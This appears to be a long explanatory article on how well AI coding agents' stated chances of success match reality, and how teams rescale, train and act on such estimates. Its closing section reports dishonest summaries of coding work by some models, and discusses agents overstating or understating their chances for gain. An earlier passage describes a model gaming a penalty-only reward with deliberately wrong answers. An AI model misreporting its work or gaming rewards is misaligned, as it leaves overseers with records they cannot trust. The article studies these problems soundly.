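A formula fitted on one mix of easy and hard tasks can fail on another. Suppose the agent with the unreliable clue exaggerates, stating a 90% chance of success when the clue points to "easy" and 80% when it points to "hard". In the original backlog, where half the bugs are easy, it fixes 75% of the bugs it rates at 90% and 45% of those it rates at 80%, so the team's formula converts 90% to 75% and 80% to 45%. The team then takes over an older project in which only a quarter of the bugs are easy.

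| Stated | After the formula | Success rate, half easy | Success rate, a quarter easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 45% | 45% | 36% |

The agent still fixes 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones. But each of its two estimates covers a mix of easy and hard bugs, and both mixes now contain more hard ones. A team with a threshold of 70% would keep giving the agent every bug it rates at 90%, although the agent now fixes only 60% of them. The formula would carry over safely only if all bugs with the same estimate had the same true chance of being fixed, so the team should refit it whenever the kind of work changes.

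### Asking for bugs

A different prompt may draw out information missing from the original estimates. Kaddour and colleagues ran the usual review of a finished patch, and also a version in which they told the model that its job was to find problems and asked for the probability only after it had looked for them.

| Model | ECE, usual review | ECE, bug-finding | AUROC, usual review | AUROC, bug-finding | Drop on solved tasks | Drop on failed tasks |
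|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42 points | 30 points | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 points | 53 points | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 points | 24 points | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt lowered the estimates by the same amount whether the patch worked or not. Subtracting 12 points from every estimate would have worked as well, and Platt scaling worked far better. For Claude, the drop was twice as large on failures as on successes. That would help rank successes above failures, but with only 27 successes the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). The difference for Gemini could also be chance (*p* = 0.18).

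One failed patch shows how a better review can catch a problem. The patch was meant to make a book catalogue return an additional identifier. The usual reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated 25%.

Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23, and every model was still overconfident. Their Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 were worse than each model would have gotten by always stating its average success rate. A team could rescale Claude's bug-finding estimates to correct their overall level while keeping any improvement the prompt had made to their ranking. But the review requires a finished patch, so it can help a team decide whether to accept the work, but not who should do it.

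Kaddour and colleagues also combined the advance estimate with the usual after-the-fact one. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's overconfidence to 29 points, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher raised its overconfidence to 44 points but also raised its AUROC to 0.68. Claude's results were similar. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC may be due to chance. If they are real, a team that rescales its estimates should choose the combination that ranks tasks best, even if it is more overconfident.

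### Showing the model its record

A model might also predict its accuracy better if shown its past results. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this on 26 open models that answer questions about images. Each model predicted its accuracy on 11 kinds of question, first without help and then after seeing earlier questions of the same kind, with its answers and whether they were right. When shown 15 earlier questions, 25 of the 26 models predicted more accurately.

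A team with such a list could count the model's right answers instead. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, the count from 15 questions will be off by about 10 points on average, so asking the model to predict its accuracy is worthwhile only if the prediction has a smaller average error. A prediction for a whole kind of task also doesn't help the team choose between two tasks of that kind.

The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, which had only a small advantage on SWE-bench Verified, uses the record of past tasks in two ways. For each new task, it retrieves past tasks and shows the model a short card for each, with a summary, the confidence the model stated, the outcome and a lesson. The model identifies any recurring kind of failure and then states its confidence again. The final estimate is the average of this number and a statistical estimate from the same record.

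In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model plays 50 rounds of a question game that scores its stated confidence. Before each new question, it reads a replay of every round and a running verdict such as "overconfident". The replay could help the model find where its errors lie. The verdict alone could do harm if the model shows the hard–easy pattern, because a model told it is overconfident might lower every estimate and so become more underconfident on easy questions. In the contract experiment, the models that benefited from seeing their failures mostly just accepted fewer contracts.

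### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to give better estimates, by rewarding it according to a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is one. If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

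The model can't influence the first term on the right by changing its estimate, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The square matters. If the penalty were just the distance between the estimate and the outcome, exaggeration would pay, as the average penalties for a task with a 70% chance of success show:

| Stated | Squared penalty | Unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
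| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the squared penalty from that reward. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, a model that accurately states its probability *p* of being right receives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer rated at 0% receives 0, while an answer accurately rated at 50% receives an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19.

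The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in separate runs on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the information to answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, calibration reward | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, calibration |
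|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 37 points | 3 points | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 46 points | 21 points | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 26 points | 10 points | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 49 points | 25 points | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly fell, and the estimates improved in both level and ranking, which rescaling cannot achieve. But they were still off by more than 20 points on unfamiliar datasets, so a team could not assume that training on one kind of work would fix the estimates for another. The reward improved calibration much more than a prompt did. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34, while the model trained with the reward reached 9 points even without writing an analysis.

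#### Rewards for advance estimates

All these estimates came after the answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence first, and rewards it when that confidence is close to the share of several attempts that succeed. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give one estimate before the answer and another after it. It compares the first with the success rate over all attempts at the question, and the second with whether that particular answer is correct. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% relative to the best method that trained a single estimate, and gave the best AUROC.

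An advance estimate can be compared with the model's success rate or with the outcome of a single attempt. Under a squared penalty, the best estimate is the success rate in both cases, because the outcomes of single attempts average out to it. This contradicts Finlay and colleagues' argument that using a single attempt would train the model to predict the wrong thing. The success rate is still the better target, because it is less affected by luck.

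#### An agent that acts in steps

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applied the Brier reward to the agents that play the household game ALFWorld, scoring the confidence stated at every step against the eventual outcome of the attempt. Over all steps, the 7-billion-parameter agent's ECE fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. An agent trained only to use the right output format did not improve.

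Most of that drop may simply reflect lower estimates. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but the failed ones were much longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE near zero.

The ranking also improved, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Most of the gain came from telling tasks apart. The between-task AUROC rose in all four versions, though significantly in only one, and the within-task AUROC did not rise detectably. The trained agent also recognized likely failures sooner. At the first step, before the game had responded, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the untrained agent.

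That is close to an advance estimate, but the improvement did not lead to better choices of task. When Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the trained agents succeeded on 35% to 36% of them, and the untrained agent on 36%. In another text game, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell successful attempts from failed ones during the first few steps. In ALFWorld, the agent's highest estimates remained too high, so a team can't rely on them as signs of near-certain success.

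### Training models to solve or delegate

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose "solve" or "delegate" before attempting a question. Without this training, every model they tested on 490 mathematics problems, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it got right.

To find out which questions a model could solve, the researchers had it attempt each one five times. They labelled a mathematics question "solve" if any attempt was correct. For science questions, they required at least three correct attempts, because the questions were multiple-choice and easier to guess. They then compared two ways of training the model on these labels. In fine-tuning, the model learned to output only the correct label. In reinforcement learning, it wrote a short rationale and a decision, and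 earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise.

Several models chose "solve" so consistently that all their sampled decisions received the same reward, which gave them nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore began with questions on which a model's 16 sampled decisions were not all the same.

Decision quality in the table is the average of two F1 scores, one for "solve" and one for "delegate", measured against what the trained model could still do. Ability kept is the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems after training, as a share of its accuracy before training.

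| Model | Quality, untrained | Quality, bare labels | Ability kept, bare labels | Quality, reinforcement | Ability kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
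| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

Fine-tuning on bare labels destroyed most of the mathematical ability of four of the six models. The loss also made their decisions worse, because the labels described what each model could do before training. As training continued, Qwen3-4B's decisions on science questions matched the old labels more closely but matched its remaining ability less.

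In a separate comparison, a gentler form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, kept 99% to 100% of the mathematical ability of the two smallest Qwen models. However, its decision quality was only 0.73 and 0.62, against 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. Other kinds of calibration training can also damage a model's abilities. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that one method left general language ability intact when the training and test data were alike, but lowered average accuracy by 21.3 points when they differed.

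#### The right number of wrong choices

One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on rationales from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. These figures imply that it could have solved more than half of the 17.6% of problems it delegated. The version trained by reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

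#### Local and cloud models

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues then let the two smallest models pass problems to Qwen3-235B, a far larger model running in the cloud. The table shows the share of the 490 mathematics problems each arrangement answered correctly.

| Who answers | Qwen3-1.7B as local model | Qwen3-4B as local model |
|---|---|---|
| Always the local model | 60% | 69% |
| Random choice, same number of cloud calls | 65% | 72% |
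| Trained local model decides | 73% | 80% |
| Always the cloud model | 86% | 86% |

The 4-billion-parameter model handed off only 73 problems. Solving all of them would have raised accuracy by at most 15 points, and handing them off raised it by 11. Each decision took 0.39 seconds on average. The 11-point gain is a much clearer benefit than the 1.5 points gained by using gpt-oss-120b's estimates to choose between one attempt and self-correction.

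The labels are imperfect for this use because the local model gets only one attempt. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so the problem will usually be labelled "solve". In a further experiment on science questions, the researchers rewarded each decision by the chosen model's chance of success, minus a charge for using the cloud. Under this reward, it is best to delegate when the cloud model's advantage exceeds the charge, which is the same assignment rule as before. The trained model chose better than the other practical methods they tried, but they had to train a separate version for every charge. For a team whose stakes change from bug to bug, a probability is more flexible than a decision with a built-in threshold.

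#### New subjects

Some of the skill carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. On 722 short Python problems, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-1.7B's decision quality from 0.36 to 0.64, and training on science raised Qwen3-4B's from 0.41 to 0.63. The science-trained Qwen3-4B chose to solve 97% of the easy problems, 64% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones, while the untrained version chose to solve nearly all of them. Transfer was weaker elsewhere. Qwen3-4B reached only 0.51 on science questions after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

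The decisions were also partly specific to the model. On the coding problems, they followed the model's own success rate more closely than that of OLMoE-1B-7B, a model from another developer. Delegating the same number of problems, but choosing those OLMoE failed most often, lowered decision quality by 0.05 to 0.06. But OLMoE is only one small model, so the trained models may have learned what is difficult for similar models rather than anything specific to their own abilities. Short Python problems are also very different from bugs in a large project.

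### Whether any remedy removes the hard–easy pattern

No remedy has yet been shown to remove the hard–easy pattern from advance estimates. The closest evidence concerns estimates that models make after attempting a mathematics problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B trained with the reward that Damani and colleagues had devised. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower, which suggests a slope of about 0.25. The training had improved average calibration, but the estimates were still almost as insensitive to difficulty as those of many untrained models.

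Wang and colleagues trace this to the estimates that models give before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. If a model almost never states 20%, training can almost never reinforce that estimate on hard problems, where it would receive a higher reward, so the model only shifts between a few high numbers.

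Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the problem's success rate and the outcome of that attempt. For a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, correct responses get 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average across all attempts is still 60%. They include equally many examples of every target, so the model trains on low estimates as often as high ones. It learns the reasoning only from correct responses.

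With this stage added, the average ECE fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 on eight mathematics sets and from 31.2 to 18.2 on eight sets from other subjects. The AUROC rose on both. Across the mathematics sets, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96. But the correlation can be high even when the slope is low, as experiments on people in the 1970s showed, and an average error of 18 points in other subjects is large enough for the hard–easy pattern to remain.

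Improving calibration on hard tasks can also worsen it on easy ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognize uncertainty on difficult questions. Their calibration became somewhat worse on easy questions but improved much more on hard ones. The net effect depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If nine tenths of a team's bugs are easy, losing 1 point of calibration on those cancels a gain of 9 points on the rest.

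## How people use a system's stated chance of success

In many teams, a person will act on the agent's estimate. An engineer might use it first to assign the bug and later to decide how closely to review the patch. The hard–easy pattern would lead her to trust the agent too much on hard bugs and too little on easy ones. Suppose an uncaught bad patch does $100 of damage, a thorough review always catches a bad patch, and the estimates follow the earlier line *c* = 0.4 + 0.5*p*.

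| Bug | Cost of review | True chance | Estimate | Expected damage, by the estimate | Expected damage, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $50 | 40% | 60% | $40 | $60 |
| Easy | $10 | 96% | 88% | $12 | $4 |

If she takes the estimates at face value, she skips the review of the hard patch, which was worth its cost, and pays $10 to avoid $4 of damage on the easy bug. If she subtracts 15 points from every estimate, she reviews the hard patch, but the easy one looks even riskier.

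### Learning to discount the number

People can learn to correct a distorted confidence scale, at least under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score was informative. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four versions of it for 50 trials.

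| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it.

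Li and Steyvers modeled the learning as a straight line in log-odds, the same form as Platt scaling, with a slope and intercept that shift a little after every trial. According to the fitted model, people first believed that an AI stating 50% would be right about 65% of the time. After 50 trials, their beliefs were close to the AI's real accuracy at each confidence level in every version except the reversed one.

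A coding team would have a harder time using an AI's estimates. The AI's scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.998, compared with 0.64 for the best advance estimates in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. If half the tasks succeed and the estimates for successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width, a team making the best possible use of estimates with an AUROC of 0.64 would predict the outcome correctly only about 60% of the time. Feedback is also slower, because a team may not find out for weeks that a patch was bad.

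### Letting an AI act unseen

When people can watch a system work, they seem to rely more on what they see than on its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin that tested both. Stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

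*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision much like assigning a bug. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team drafted two AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one phase, an AI could answer without anyone seeing its answer first. If the answer was wrong, the team could lose points and be shut out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did.

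Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which got 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew every answer in advance. Most mutings (73%) came later than ideal. Some delay is unavoidable, since a team learns that an AI is unreliable only by watching it fail. The 18% that came too early were early by almost ten questions on average, so a few teams muted a useful AI after a bad start. In one match, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

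In the other phase, the players agreed on an answer, then saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the AIs' answers to 81.7% afterward. Picking one of the AIs at random would have given 59.4%. When one of the researchers coded the reasons for the players' decisions from video, agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% and confidence scores for 2.2%.

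The players lost little by ignoring the scores, because the few decisions that relied on them were right 52.3% of the time. The 16 systems came from different builders and their scores had no common scale, so a 93% from one could not be compared with an 87% from another. Players did learn which AI to believe. When the two AIs disagreed, players chose the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later.

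### Confidence conveyed in words

Most people who use a chatbot see no number and have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities that the models computed internally. On multiple-choice questions, people also generally thought the models more accurate than they were.

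Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Oppenheimer, a researcher on the chatbot prediction study, told Bittel that people learn from birth to read one another's hesitation and furrowed brows, and that they get fewer such cues from an AI.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, to simulate a model that expresses its confidence honestly. People's estimates became better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing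 when to distrust a system is more useful to someone who can do the task herself, such as an engineer who can fix the bug an agent is working on.

### Calibrated numbers and joint results

People may not act properly on a stated probability even when it is accurate. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people a model's probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second experiment, people decided whether to approve loans. Rescaling the rain model's probabilities cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, but this was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts.

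Nizri and colleagues then applied prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under risk overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the parameter value they used for Americans, people act on a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and on a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. They therefore stretched the displayed numbers, showing 90% when the calibrated probability was 79%. People's decisions followed the stretched numbers more closely than any of the alternatives, although they reported no more trust in the model. This is evidence that people followed the forecasts, not that they decided better, and the rain experiment had only 30 people for each version.

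If people respond to an agent's estimates in the same way, they strengthen the hard–easy pattern. On the line used above, the estimate rises from 45% to 85% as the true chance rises from 10% to 90%. A reader who weights probabilities as the theory predicts would act as if the estimate rose only from about 43% to 73%. Spreading the displayed estimates further apart would help this reader but mislead a colleague who applies a fixed threshold to them.

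Other experiments have had mixed results. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reviews one in which people did better when the confidence scores were deliberately skewed, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. A study by Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence made people's trust more appropriate but did not improve joint decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so neither could rely on the other for the hard ones.

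Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, whose work the same review describes, offer a theoretical reason why ordinary calibration can fail. A person often has information that the model lacks. For example, an engineer may be able to recognize the easy ones among the 400 bugs. The agent's estimates would then have to be calibrated separately for the bugs she feels sure about and those she doubts. In practice, that means recording her guess beside the agent's estimate before comparing either with the outcome.

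### Confidence ratings in products

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has put advance estimates into a product that teams use to assign work. Since May 2025, Devin has rated its confidence as green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan, and when it answers a question about the code. It proceeds by itself if the rating is green, but waits for a person to approve the plan if the rating is yellow or red. It can also rate a whole backlog without starting any of the work.

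Cognition's instructions for planning a backlog use green for work that Devin can handle alone and red for work best left to a human engineer. Yellow means that Devin has specific questions, and answering them often turns the rating green. A team can also use the rating to assign work by having a green label start it automatically.

Devin rates its confidence with one of three colors, and Cognition chooses the cut-offs between them. In the earlier examples, the team's threshold was 95% for a trivial bug and 33% for a hard one, so no single cut-off for green suits both. If the ratings follow the hard–easy pattern, Devin will start some hard tasks that a person should have looked at first, and will wait for approval on some easy ones.

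Cognition writes that its data show the scores to be "highly correlated with success", but gives no figures. A correlation would not be enough, because the colors could rank tickets well while the team accepted only half of the green work. The share of tasks that succeeded at each color would be more useful, and Cognition appears to have much of the data needed to calculate it. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* counts a session with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) as productive only if someone merged it into the project. The company did publish a measure of fit for that work, a correlation of 0.74 for its estimates of how many hours of labor a session represents.

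*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2025) analyzed more than 24 million interactions with another deployed product, a code-completion tool that suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. Rescaling the model's confidence scores generally did not make them more reliable. Adjusting them to a particular user or project sometimes helped a little, depending on how much data was available.

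System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's tests and risks, are another place to look for calibration results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the card's definition of honesty includes calibration. But the tests it describes mainly concern invented facts and questions with false premises. They show whether a model makes things up when it answers, not whether it can forecast its success at a task such as fixing a bug. Developers seem to have published very little that would let a buyer judge a model's advance estimates.

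### Cues from past work

A team could instead judge an agent by its record. Cognition reports that people merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. Amplifying (2026), which tracks public projects, puts the share at 60.3% for June to August 2026. A team can't use either figure to judge the agent's chance of fixing a particular bug, and a merge is weak evidence of quality if nobody reviewed the change. In Amplifying's sample of 120 merged pull requests, the median time to merge was 22 minutes overall, 19 minutes without human review and more than 13 hours with it. Most of the sample was therefore probably merged without human review.

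Records are more useful when they distinguish kinds of task. Cognition offers a simple rule that Devin can most likely do a task that would take a person three hours or less. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a more detailed system built from Chatbot Arena votes, in which people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. An algorithm sorts the prompts into 30 types and calculates how often each model wins on each type. The system sends each new request to the model with the best record on its type, and shows the user the type so they can correct it. If voters often declared ties on that type, the system adds a safeguard, such as having a second model check the work.

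Gu showed that knowing the type of task improves predictions of which model will win a comparison, but did not test the cues on users. Comparison results also measure success only indirectly. A model can win with a wrong answer that reads well, and two models can tie because both solved an easy problem.

Telling people how often an AI has been right may not be enough to make them use that information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing its answers. If the questions were typical for the AI, they would have done far better by copying it. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. The quiz players, who watched their AI teammates succeed and fail, adopted correct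 AI answers far more readily. But they were also playing for points with systems they had chosen, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Incentives to misstate

So far the agent's estimates have been honest, though often wrong. Now suppose an outside company owns the agent, and the team gives it every bug it says it has at least a 60% chance of fixing. The table shows the company's average earnings per bug it takes on under three invented contracts. The figures for the first and third leave out running costs.

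| Contract | Bug with a 10% chance | Bug with a 90% chance | Most profitable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for each bug assigned, whatever happens | +$20 | +$20 | 60% or more for both |
| Fixed monthly fee; each attempt costs the company $5 | −$5 | −$5 | below 60% for both |
| $12 for each fix, $18 penalty for each failure | −$15 | +$9 | below 60% for the first, 60% or more for the second |

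The company does best by overstating the chance of success under the first contract and by understating it under the second. The third works because its stakes are a tenth of the team's own. In the original example, a fix by the agent left the team $120 better off than using the engineer, and a failure left it $180 worse off. The company therefore gains $12 from a fix and loses $18 from a failure, so it wants only the bugs with a chance above 18/30, or 60%. It still has no reason to distinguish a 65% chance from a 95% chance, and giving it one would take a proper scoring rule.

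The agent collects no fee, but its maker chooses its training, its instructions and the cut-offs for its colors. Training can also unintentionally encourage overstatement. Many developers train models using a second model that learns to imitate people's ratings of answers. tianpan.co's *Your Model's Confidence Score Is a Vibe, Not a Probability* (2026), an engineering blog article, argues that these second models systematically give higher ratings to answers that sound confident.

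There is plenty of evidence that models misstate their abilities, but little evidence that they do so to gain something. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models lost money because their estimates were too high, so exaggerating did not benefit them. None of the experiments described so far was designed to detect a model whose stated chance of success differs from its internal estimate. One test would be to keep the bugs the same and vary what the prompt says about the reward for getting the work. If the estimates changed but the success rate did not, the reward might be the reason. The test would need a control with an irrelevant change of wording, since Xu and colleagues found that merely assigning a model a race, gender and age lowered its estimates.

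Misreporting of finished work is better documented. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for those models puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A team that used Sonnet 4.6's summaries to record its successes would have had an inaccurate record, and any correction to the model's stated chances of success based on that record would also have been wrong.

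A team can rely on a system's estimates if it has checked for itself how often the system succeeded at each stated value, and if the model, the prompt and the maker's pay haven't changed since. Otherwise the estimates need a check, as would claims from any party that may gain from the decision. Ordinary use exposes overstatement, because the agent fails at work it predicted it could do, but it doesn't expose understatement.

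To find out whether the agent understates its chances, the team has to try it on some of the red tickets anyway. Twenty chosen at random are enough for a rough answer. If the agent can fix only 10% of red tickets, it will fix five or more of the 20 about 4% of the time. If it can fix 40% of them, it will fix four or fewer about 5% of the time.

### The case for asking anyway

Cash, who found that chatbots often became more overconfident after a test, still advised users in Bittel's article to ask a chatbot how confident it is when the question matters, because an admission of low confidence is a good sign that they shouldn't trust the answer. This makes sense for a system that usually overstates its chance of success, since a low number goes against that tendency and is therefore more informative than a high one. For example, direct attempts rarely solved the mathematics problems to which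 gpt-oss-120b gave the lowest chance of success. An agent rewarded for avoiding work has a reason to understate its chances, so its high numbers deserve more belief than its low ones.

The reason given with an estimate can also be useful. Devin's yellow rating comes with questions that a person can answer before the work starts. An engineer who read the reason for the 45% estimate on Kaddour and colleagues' dark-mode task could have supplied the exact name of the setting in a minute, even if the estimate was wrong.
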